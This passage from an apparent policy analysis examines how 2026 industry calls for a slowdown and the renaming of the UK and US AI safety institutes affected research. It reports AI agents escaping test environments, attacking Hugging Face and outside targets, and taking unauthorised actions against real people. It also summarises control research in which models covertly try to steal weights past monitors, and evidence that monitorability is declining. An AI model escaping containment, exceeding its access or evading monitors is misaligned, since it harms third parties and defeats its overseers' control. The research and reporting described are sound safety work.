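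Anthropic is a rough comparison, because its models had also broken out of test environments that summer and it no longer had a rule requiring a pause. In mid-August it said that no pause on its most capable models would be necessary if it followed the safeguards in a new 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by 2 September the company had disclosed a temporary halt to some advanced training. A serious incident can apparently lead to a pause without a written rule. The comparison is limited, though, because it covers only two companies and OpenAI's example may have influenced Anthropic.

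The framework also left OpenAI considerable discretion, because the company decides whether a model has reached the threshold and writes the safeguards itself. In July, experts told Fortune that the models in the Hugging Face attack might already have crossed the threshold. Some work on Astra continued where it met the new requirements, which is compatible with a rule that lets development resume once OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards. By 18 August OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so the rule it had just applied might be changed or dropped.

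Even with these doubts, this is better evidence of an effect on research than the White House scores, because it includes a written condition, a dated decision that referred to it, and specific changes to the work on the model concerned. The framework probably explains some of the restrictions on Astra, but the attack explains the wider pause in training at least as well as the framework does.

### The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

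Company leaders then began to talk about slowing the whole industry. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that Anthropic wrote in June that the world should have the option of a slowdown, but indicated that it would not pause alone. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that they asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if necessary. By early September, Pachocki had gone further, writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding "at maximum speed for much longer", and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

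On 8 September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned. He said that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. His post soon had more than 115 million views. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He is therefore unlikely to have been trying to raise Anthropic's value, a common suspicion about warnings from people in the industry, though his judgement could still be wrong.

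Four days later Amodei published an essay calling for companies to improve their models more slowly. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote the same day that they agreed that the pace should slow. The resignation may explain the timing of these calls and the attention they received, but the July statement and Pachocki's comments show that the idea was already spreading among senior staff.

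The most specific proposal in Amodei's essay was to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. He committed Anthropic to doing this whatever others did, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the other proposals, which included common safety standards and an international "speed limit" on models that can develop better versions of themselves. Most of these depended on cooperation between companies or governments. Amodei wanted to slow from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", a difference that would be hard to measure.

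Amodei also asked the government for a narrow waiver from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that companies could discuss safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. On 18 September four people who pay for AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they accused the leaders of agreeing to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, which would make a subscription less valuable. The plaintiffs did not object to a company slowing down on its own.

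The plaintiffs are in effect arguing that the executives made an agreement by publicly endorsing one another's statements. A court could accept this even if nobody had yet delayed an experiment, so the case is poor evidence that research slowed. But lawyers may now advise companies to avoid joint limits and act separately, which would be a serious obstacle for leaders who say they can't slow down unless others do too.

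There were few signs of a slowdown in the weeks that followed. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AI Safety Newsletter*, reported that GPT-6 Astra was released on 15 September, three days after Altman endorsed a slower pace and less than six weeks after OpenAI had said the model might be a Critical risk. The newsletter also covered discussions in late September between companies about auditing one another, and an accord that six companies signed with the White House in October. These were further commitments, which may change practice later. OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. That could ease the pressure to release products, although companies postpone going public for many reasons.

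OpenAI did pause training again. Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a secure test environment the previous weekend, for the second time. That escape explains the pause better than the statements of 12 September do. So by December, the known changes did not show that the calls themselves had slowed research.

If the calls have an effect, evaluators' access should change first, since companies can change it without agreement from competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI could name the evaluators' organisations and say when those organisations' staff started, which systems they can inspect and whether they can publish criticism without permission. Job advertisements for monitoring and alignment should also increase relative to those for making models more capable.

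A slower pace would take longer to detect. If companies did slow down, gaps between major releases should lengthen and scores on independent tests should rise more slowly. Release dates alone could mislead, because a company can delay a launch while it continues training and uses the model internally. The computing power used in the largest training runs would be a better measure if companies disclosed it. The most informative event would be a pause that did not follow an escape or an attack, especially if companies whose leaders had not joined the calls to slow down kept their previous pace.

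## The United Kingdom: from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

Ministers set a government institute's name, budget and instructions, whereas a company can rewrite its own safety pledges. In February 2025, Peter Kyle renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that its work "won't change". This was mostly true of its tests of advanced models. Its alignment research grew, although the new name had seemed to threaten it. The clearest changes were a small new team on crime and the end of a plan to study bias, which had produced little or no published work.

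### Four names in under two years

The institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large, general-purpose AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The government announced £100 million for it in April 2023. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the taskforce would spend the money on infrastructure for these models and buying them for public services. At first, its main aims were wide adoption and "sovereign" British capability. Ministers also wanted the models to be safe, largely so that businesses and the public would trust them enough to use them.

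The UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) records that ministers changed the taskforce's name to the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, to acknowledge its role in evaluating risks from the most advanced systems. It still had the £100 million and the job of finding public uses for AI, but it now had a research team and seven advisers. Three advisers, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, held national security posts. Another, Paul Christiano, came from the Alignment Research Center. The taskforce was taking advice on both security and alignment before its name included either "safety" or "security".

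In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI). The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the institute's mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The government left work on AI adoption with the science department. It also promised to repeat the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it needed the money. By February 2024 AISI had hired 23 technical researchers and was aiming for a team of 50 to 60 by the end of the year.

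The change during 2023 was larger than the one in 2025, because a body set up to spread AI through the economy became one that tests it for dangers. Ministers had announced the £100 million mainly for infrastructure and procurement, but by November they were citing it as evidence that Britain spent more on AI safety than any other country. The taskforce had hired safety researchers by then, so the new description had some basis, but the £100 million is a poor measure of what Britain was spending on safety research.

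The institute kept growing under its fourth name. By mid-2026 AISI reported £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff and over £15 million for grants. Ministers did not specify an amount when they promised annual funding in 2023, so it is unclear whether the budget rose or fell when the name changed. In July 2026 the government broke up the science department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office (UK government, *Machinery of Government changes*). In October the Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million but did not specify over how many years (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

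### What the 2025 announcement implied

Kyle ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech and announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. As an example, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* cites research on how to stop people using AI to make child sexual abuse images. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, Kyle's written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), said that the new name reflected the priorities staff "have always focussed on".

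Kyle's "always" does not match the institute's founding plan. In 2023 the government listed four likely areas for early tests: misuse by malicious people, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. The second area included biased outputs, systemic discrimination and harm to privacy. The government also suggested that the institute might develop ways to find bias in training data.

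The government had also changed what it meant by "security". In 2023 it defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attack or theft, and AI safety as preventing harms of every kind, including social and economic ones. By those definitions, testing whether a chatbot could help someone make a chemical weapon was safety work. In 2025 Kyle used "security" for serious risks with security implications, which included the risk that such a test measures. The institute could therefore keep working on many of the same subjects under its new name.

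Kyle put different weight on these risks for different audiences. When he announced the name in Munich, he said that Britain would "reject the doomsayers and the pessimists" (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). But he left room for research on loss of control in his letter explaining the name to a parliamentary committee, where he wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the government could not ignore this.

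Many observers expected a narrower institute. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* predicted that the institute would move away from bias, free speech and "the risks of AI" towards cybersecurity and crime. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* was "deeply concerned" that its remit no longer included bias. AI Now, a research institute that studies the social effects of AI, saw the institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a turn towards military and national security uses.

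These readings can be tested against the institute's later research. If Kyle was right, the mix of subjects should have stayed roughly the same, apart from the new work on crime. If the critics were right, research on social effects should have shrunk. If "security" meant cyber-attacks and weapons, work on those should have grown at the expense of alignment, which has less to do with today's criminals and hostile states.

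### Counting the institute's publications

AISI published 97 posts on its blog between February 2024 and 26 October 2026, 25 of them before it was renamed. The table lists each post under one main subject, based on its title and one-line description. "Other" covers software, testing methods, safeguards against misuse in general, partnerships and news about the organisation.

| Main subject | Before the renaming | Rest of 2025 | January to October 2026 |
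|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and other societal effects | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Criminal misuse | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Cyber and biological risk | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Alignment and loss of control | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Other | 19 | 18 | 16 |
| Total | 25 | 31 | 41 |

Posts on alignment and loss of control increased the most, from two before the renaming to 17 after it. The institute was also publishing more overall, about 3.5 posts a month compared with two before, but this subject's share still tripled, from 8% to 24%. If the renaming had led the institute to neglect alignment, one would expect that share to have fallen.

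All ten cyber and biological posts came out after the middle of February 2026, at least a year after the renaming. If Kyle's announcement had moved researchers onto these subjects, some results would probably have appeared sooner. However, the institute keeps part of this work secret. It left the details of its biology and chemistry research out of its published agenda, so it may have done work in 2025 that it didn't publish.

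The figures on societal effects can support either side. Posts on the subject rose slightly as a share of all posts, from 8% to 11%. But excluding the "other" posts, their share fell from a third (two of six) to about a fifth (eight of 38). Six posts are too few to establish what the institute's balance was before the renaming. The evidence on bias is clearer, because no title or description mentions it in either period.

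The institute's blog records what it chose to publicise, and one post may describe a year of experiments while another announces a conference. Some posts also fit two subjects. In 2026 the institute reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a cyber test. The table lists this post under loss of control, but it could also fit under cyber risk. Moving a few such posts would not remove the growth in alignment, though it could change the order of the other subjects.

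The institute's tests of new models, most of which fall in the "other" row, seem to have continued with little change. In May 2024 AISI described testing models for cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities and for the strength of their safeguards. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) summarises two years of testing in almost the same fields, plus human influence, meaning how AI can persuade or manipulate people. Because those two years include work under both names, this is good evidence for Kyle's claim that this part of the work would not change.

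### Bias and societal research

AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published less than three months after the renaming, no longer covered bias and discrimination, but it did include other work on society, such as studies of how chatbots persuade people and of the one-sided emotional bonds that users can form with them. It also listed "societal resilience" as a new activity for 2025, covering overreliance on AI, changes in the labour market and the spread of AI-generated content.

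Some of this research followed. In April 2025 the institute announced 20 grants for "systemic safety", from a competition that had opened under its old name. It also published work on whether chatbots misinform voters, a large study of AI persuasion that appeared in *Science*, and a pilot study of workplace productivity. The critics were right that ministers had dropped bias as a research topic, but the institute continued to study social harm.

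The effect on bias research is hard to measure because the institute had made so little work on it public. Ministers seem to have cancelled the work while it was still a plan. That could still be a loss, since the institute might have started the research later, with access to unreleased models that university researchers lack. Kyle's letter assigned bias to other programmes in the science department, including a competition for projects to reduce discrimination. When the government broke up that department in 2026, its fact sheet did not specify where the work on bias would go.

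### A new team on crime

The criminal misuse team is the best example of the announcement changing the institute's work. AISI advertised for a research scientist, a research engineer and someone to lead the work. The May 2025 agenda describes an experiment in which staff and government partners wrote requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement, reworded them to make a large set, and gave them to several models. Another model then graded each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal.

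The experiment measured whether models would comply, but not whether their answers would make a criminal more successful. It used text only and allowed one request at a time. The institute planned to improve on this by comparing people who had AI with people who had only internet search. Early in 2026 it published a method for assessing how much AI helps in three fraud and cybercrime scenarios.

Relabelling is an unlikely explanation, because there were new jobs, a new data set and new publications. But the team was probably already forming before the speech, since staff had run their first tests by May. It was also small compared with the rest of the institute. Three jobs were advertised, while the institute had more than 100 technical staff by mid-2026, and the blog carried only three articles about crime in 20 months.

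Kyle's letter also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and some of its later work fits that instruction. In July 2026 the institute published two assessments of the hacking abilities of Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. One found that recent open models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. But these models had also become much more capable, which would have been a reason to test them even without the instruction.

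### Alignment under the name of security

In March 2025, a month after the renaming, AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* described research on preventing developers from losing control of highly intelligent systems. The agenda that followed in May went well beyond present-day threats, and one of its aims was to keep AI systems honest "as they scale past AGI to superintelligence".

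The planned research seems unlikely to have been designed to suit the word "security". It combines mathematics with experiments. Researchers try to prove that training that runs to completion must produce an honest system, at least on certain kinds of question, and then look for evidence that real training reaches that point. One approach is debate, in which AI systems argue over an answer so that a person can judge work too complex to check alone. A known difficulty is that a dishonest system may quickly produce an argument so tangled that an honest one would need an impractically long time to refute it.

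A separate team works on control, which means preventing a model from causing harm even if its aims are bad. The team built realistic copies of the software that AI companies use. In these copies, a model does a legitimate task while trying to carry out a forbidden one, such as stealing another model's weights. Researchers test whether a monitoring system catches it. The team released these environments as ControlArena for others to use.

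The institute also paid for alignment research elsewhere. A UK government press release on its Challenge Fund, a grant scheme, named human oversight as a priority. In it, Hogarth described alignment and oversight as key open questions in "technical AI safety", so the word "safety" was still in use. In February 2026 the Alignment Project, a fund that the institute runs with outside partners, announced its first 60 grants and total funding of £27 million. The 20 systemic safety grants, capped at £200,000 each, could have totalled at most £4 million. The £27 million includes partners' contributions and may also have to cover later grants, so it does not show how the government divided its own money.

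There are too few job advertisements for a before-and-after count. One of them, AISI's *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*, is for a team that combines two areas the 2025 agenda had treated separately. The areas overlap because a model that can break into computers is more dangerous if it also escapes its operators' control, so it is harder to distinguish security work from alignment work.

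The institute's work on monitoring crosses the same boundary. Developers often use one AI model to check another's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. The institute called this a priority area in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December. While testing unreleased models, it had tracked several properties that make monitoring possible. Many were weakening, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues wrote in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some were weakening faster than they had expected. Their paper built on a May 2026 report in which the institute had predicted this decline.

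The institute's cyber research grew at the same time. In 2026 it found that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every few months, and that the doubling was speeding up. GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. The institute reported these results alongside its alignment work, with no visible sign that one had displaced the other.

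### Why the agenda survived

The simplest explanation is that the institute's staff shaped its work more than its name did. Geoffrey Irving, who had proposed the debate method with colleagues in 2018, was already chief scientist in 2024 and still was in mid-2026. Hogarth was chair throughout. Chris Summerfield, recruited to lead research on societal impacts, also stayed. Staff hired for one kind of research tend to continue it after a name change. This accounts well for the continued work on alignment and model testing, but it does not explain the new crime team or the formal exclusion of bias.

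Another possibility is that the new name protected the work. A minister who wanted faster economic growth and rejected "doomsayers" could still defend spending on national security, and the institute could fit much of its research under that heading. For example, AISI (2025) introduced ten conference papers, on subjects from misuse to loss of control, as evidence for "AI security". The new name was also closer to the priorities of the US government, which dropped "safety" from its own institute's name later in 2025, and this might have made cooperation easier.

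The growth in staff, grants and funding fits this account, but it could also have happened if the name had made no difference. There is no public evidence that ministers or managers chose the word "security" to protect the institute, or that it prevented planned cuts. The institute had already survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government under its old name. Australia's institute still had "safety" in its name in May 2026, so at least one government could use the word. Minutes or emails from late 2024 could settle the matter if they showed managers discussing what the institute would lose by keeping its name.

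Advances in AI best explain the timing. The cyber posts multiplied in 2026, as models became able to carry out long attacks without help. After its own agents misbehaved, the institute changed the security of its tests, investigated why one model had attacked outside targets and looked for similar behaviour in another. These incidents were enough to prompt that research without a minister's speech. Kyle also cited rising capabilities "relevant to national security" as a reason for the new focus, so the same advances may have influenced both the institute's name and its work.

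Improvements in models cannot explain why bias was removed from the institute's remit, since better models can discriminate too. Removing it was a political choice, as was the partnership with the Home Office. A difference-in-differences comparison might have separated the technical and political influences more precisely, but the American institute, the most obvious comparison, was going through its own political change.

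By late 2026 the institute was also influencing ministers. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) shows that he quoted a letter the institute had sent the day before, which warned that companies "are now using AI to build their next models". Because the institute's staff were raising this issue before Burnham was, any increase in its research on the subject in 2027 would not necessarily be a result of his speech.

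## The United States: removing the word safety from federal AI programmes

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, four months after Britain dropped "safety" from its own institute's name. Britain had also dropped bias as a research topic, and the American agency stopped asking its partners for work on fairness, but both governments remained interested in chemical, biological and cyber risks. The British institute had steady leadership, while the American one lost at least three directors and by 2026 had about an eighth of the British budget.

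American documents clearly show what officials wanted from researchers. There is much less evidence of what the researchers then did, because the government published almost nothing about the work of the institute's outside partners, and in 2026 the centre stopped publishing its own test results.

### The consortium's terms, line by line

The institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST also set up a consortium of companies, universities and non-profit groups. Members sign a research agreement and contribute expertise, data, models or facilities. NIST has rewritten the agreement's terms twice, so the versions can be compared.

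NIST's November 2023 notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium*, sets out the consortium's original terms. WIRED reported on the March 2025 revision in an article that EMEA Tribune also published, under the title *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias' From Powerful Models*. In May 2026 NIST announced that the group would become the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, with six task groups. NIST's page for applicants, last updated that October, lists the skills the agency now wants.

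| Subject | November 2023 | March 2025, according to WIRED | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI" | Adds "human flourishing", competitiveness and America's global position in AI | "the development and use of AI" |
| Safety, responsibility and fairness | Listed among the skills members could offer | Removed | Still absent, and "trustworthy AI" is absent too |
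| Attacks on AI systems | "AI Red Teaming" | No change reported | "security vulnerabilities" |
| Authenticating digital content | One of nine tasks | Removed | No task group |
| Bias | Fairness listed as a skill | Members should prioritise "reducing ideological bias" | A task group on bias and other flaws, for intelligence analysis |
| Chemical and biological risk | Part of a general task on harmful capabilities | No change reported | Its own task group |

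The list of skills shrank from 17 to 11. NIST kept ten, including measurement, testing, interpretability and economic analysis, and added one, security vulnerabilities. The seven it dropped were safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, fairness, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), human-AI interaction, and "socio-technical methodologies", which study technology together with the society that uses it.

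Some of these deletions could be relabelling. An engineer who offered red-teaming in 2023 could now offer the same work as expertise in security vulnerabilities, and a safety researcher might qualify under testing or interpretability. But fairness and socio-technical research have no obvious replacement label. Someone who measures whether a lending model disadvantages poorer applicants could still join as an expert in testing, but NIST no longer asks for that kind of test.

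The new vocabulary came from politicians. The 2024 Republican platform supported AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing" (quoted in The National). In January 2025, President Trump issued an executive order calling for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Smith (2025) pointed out in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* that NIST's March terms echoed the order.

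Stella Biderman, who heads Eleuther, a non-profit that worked with the institute, told WIRED that the changes came "pretty much" straight from the White House. She was not surprised that the institute had to rewrite its plan "to continue to exist". If she was right, the institute may have adopted the new wording partly to protect itself. WIRED could not establish whether anyone at the White House had helped to write it, and was unsure whether most researchers would work differently as a result.

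The 2026 terms are easier to trace. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended using the consortium to create ways of measuring AI that would promote its development. NIST cited the plan as a mandate when it renamed the consortium (NIST, 2026). The rhetoric therefore came first and reached the agency through an instruction it had to follow.

### What the consortium's members did

Four of the six new task groups work on measurement methods. They draft testing standards, build tools for assessing risks and impacts, look for gaps in the science of evaluation, and write templates for documenting models and data. These subjects would also have fitted the 2023 notice.

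The group on Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations works with IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. The group covers misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and susceptibility to attack. Researchers therefore still study bias and misinformation, but the stated goal is to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. In 2023 NIST wanted to align AI with "our societal norms and values", a much broader reason to study bias.

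NIST said it was "restarting" the chemical and biological group, so the group's work had evidently stopped. In its July 2026 *AI Consortium FAQs*, NIST told members that much of the earlier work would continue and that activities should "resume in earnest" in August. A long pause could have affected every subject, including those the administration favoured.

FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the agency had not released records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. Membership had grown from about 200 organisations to about 280, but a large membership is poor evidence of research. Without those records, outsiders cannot tell how much work on fairness the members had done before March 2025, or whether any of it ended because of the new terms. The same problem applies to the British institute's work on bias.

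In 2023 NIST promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". By July 2026 it allowed members to describe their involvement only in a statement NIST had written for them. They could share posts about the consortium on social media if NIST had published them first, and the agency asked to see opinion articles before publication. These rules make members less likely to explain publicly which projects have changed.

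The terms probably influence laboratories less than grant conditions do. NIST asks members for contributions in its notices and does not mention paying them, so a university group with other funding could continue to study fairness outside the consortium. It would lose a chance to shape federal standards, which could matter later because NIST plans to pass its draft standards to the private organisations that write the final versions. If the drafts include no test for discrimination, companies that adopt the resulting standards may not run one.

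### From safety institute to standards centre

In February 2025, before the institute was renamed, its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure. Later that month, news outlets reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*). The plan targeted people still on probation, usually their first year, which included most of the institute's staff because the institute was new.

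WIRED reported that dozens of NIST employees had lost their jobs by March, but gave no figure for the AI Safety Institute. The administration was cutting recent recruits in many agencies, including people at NIST who ran a programme to support semiconductor factories. These cuts would have threatened a young institute whatever it was called, so they are weak evidence of a campaign against safety research.

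Other signs point more directly to a change in attitude. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice-President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", and the American delegation included nobody from the institute. NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute* concludes from such events that the reform had been in preparation for some time.

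When the government announced the new name in June, it said the centre would "ensure US dominance" of AI standards, according to Robertson's *US removes 'safety' from AI Safety Institute*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had praised NIST's scientists at his confirmation hearing and proposed a "light-touch" model in which America would set standards for the world to follow. The word "standards" in the new name thus described a policy he already favoured, and it suited NIST, whose main business is standards.

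The institute's original remit included finding out whether AI models could help with cyber-attacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and whether more advanced models might become deceptive and dangerous. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) gave the centre five different priorities:

- spreading AI through the US economy
- encouraging other countries to adopt American AI
- tracking competition with China
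- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

Secure deployment could include tests for dangerous abilities, so the list does not show that the centre had stopped running them. But the list leaves out deception, and a centre that must both promote American products abroad and look for faults in them may be reluctant to publicise a serious fault in an American model.

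### Money and leadership

Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year. In June a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish it in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called even the $20 million "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities. He proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also tried to remove a limit on the number of technical experts it could hire.

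The bill would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Members of both parties were willing to give it more money under a name without "safety". However, the bill would only authorise funding up to a limit, and Congress would still have to provide the money in a later spending bill.

The centre's leadership was much less stable than its support in Congress. In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired a director and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST then took charge temporarily, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). This turnover could stall a testing programme even if its instructions had never changed, so any fall in the centre's output could be due to the turnover rather than the change in rhetoric.

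Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported in October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A Commerce Department official said Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help run the centre.

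Critics told ABC News that political staff might alter or suppress findings that the technology industry disliked. Others thought the centre might gain influence and money by being closer to the president. Both could happen, because the more the centre's results matter to the White House, the more reason the White House has to control them.

### More testing, under the name of security

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order encouraging AI developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had set 90 days. The order also created a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity and called for classified benchmarks of AI models, according to the AGORA policy database's entry *Promoting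 Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

Under President Biden, companies had also voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the institute, so the Trump administration was asking for a kind of access it had inherited from a safety programme. But it gave different reasons. Trump opened the White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, by crediting American success partly to the removal of Biden's "bureaucratic constraints", then said that advanced AI raised "new national security considerations". An accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), listed the order's predecessors, including a new national cyber strategy and the repeal of Biden's "overreaching and harmful" AI policies. By treating dangerous models as a security problem, officials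 could ask to examine them without appearing to return to the policies they had repealed.

Advances in the models explain the timing better than a change of vocabulary does. As AI became better at hacking in 2026, Britain's institute also published much more on cyber risk, though it was under no American order to do so. The two governments have different policies, so their turn to the same subject likely has a shared cause. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, too late to have prompted the June order, but the attack may have affected how officials carried it out.

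The language of security could still have influenced what the testers looked for. A test of whether a model can break into a power company's network fits under a cybersecurity order much more easily than a test of whether the model gives worse advice to women. Tests for deception are somewhere in between. A model that conceals its actions is harder to secure, but officials with only 30 days could reasonably postpone those tests.

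It is hard to tell how much testing followed. The White House completed its voluntary framework for testing in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* (2026). In August members of Congress began asking why the centre no longer published its reports on how safely particular models performed. The public would not see classified benchmarks either. The government may have been testing many more models than in 2024, but outsiders had fewer results to judge by.

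There can be good reasons for this secrecy, since a detailed report on how a model broke into a network might help criminals repeat the attack. But secrecy also prevents academic researchers from checking the tests or building on them. More government testing could therefore add little to public knowledge about AI safety.

In October 2026 Scale AI, an AI data and testing company, released a benchmark called DualChem through a partnership with the centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it is meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. The benchmark and the consortium's restarted task group are good evidence that work on chemical risk kept official support after the word "safety" was dropped.

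### "Super Intelligence": a new word for the same systems

At the end of September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their correspondence, websites and reports. The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its third name in under three years.

Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses people in almost every field. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines the term as whatever the law already calls artificial intelligence. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. A simple program for forecasting sales could qualify. Because the definition did not change, the order is an unusually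 clear case of relabelling, much like that of the company that began to call itself a nanotechnology firm after making similar products for 50 years.

Agencies have mostly complied, but not consistently. The Department of Energy announced awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects it listed still had "AI" in their names. NIST now invites consortium members to help build a "measurement science for super intelligence", but its application form has a question about their "AI expertise". Outside the executive branch, California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu expected Congress to do the same.

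The order makes keyword searches of federal documents much less reliable. A search for "artificial intelligence" could return fewer documents after September 2026 even if the government were funding more AI research. A search for "superintelligence" could return many more, although few would concern the systems safety researchers mean by the word.

The order also shows that authority over agencies is enough to change their wording but not, by itself, their research. The March 2025 terms differed because they changed the subjects NIST asked its partners to work on. They might have affected research even if the consortium had kept "safety" in its name.

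### Which subjects lost support and which gained it

Fairness lost the most, because NIST removed it from the consortium's terms and has not restored it, and the administration redefined bias as a political fault in AI models. In July 2025 Trump signed an order to stop the federal government from using models with "ideological biases or social agendas". The order gives companies that sell to the government a commercial reason to test models for political slant but not for discrimination against poorer people. An anonymous researcher who worked with the institute told WIRED that such discrimination might now go unchecked. The consortium's records are too thin to test this prediction.

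The consortium's tasks also stopped including research on authenticating digital content, although perhaps not permanently. Fifteen months later, in June 2026, the House science committee approved a bill directing NIST to support research and standards for determining where digital content comes from. The executive branch and Congress can evidently have different priorities for the same agency, so the president's language is an incomplete guide to federal research.

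The discarded vocabulary remained in use in Congress. The same committee approved a bill for the National Science Foundation to help train people who can build "trustworthy" AI systems. It also voted 29–0 to make permanent the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme from 2024 that gives academic researchers access to computing power and data. Obernolte said that researchers needed these resources to develop "safe and trustworthy AI", the phrase NIST had used in 2023. He feared that otherwise only large companies would be able to do advanced research. His argument indicates that a Republican legislator could still use "safe" to argue for academic research in 2026. The bills concern training, computing power and standards, so they do not show what happened to the foundation's own research grants on AI safety and fairness.

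Work on testing, interpretability, and chemical and biological risk continued under the new terms. Cybersecurity gained the most, through the June order and the White House's involvement in the centre. Promoting American AI and tracking China's progress also gained, though neither would usually count as safety research. The centre's total budget or staff count would therefore overstate its safety work unless these tasks were excluded.

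Loss of control, the possibility that AI systems will act against their operators' wishes, was part of the original institute's remit, but none of the centre's five priorities or the consortium's six task groups is named after it. Official interest returned after AI agents escaped their developers' control in the summer of 2026. In September Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by November he had commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers. The administration had not explained how it would check whether the companies kept the pact.

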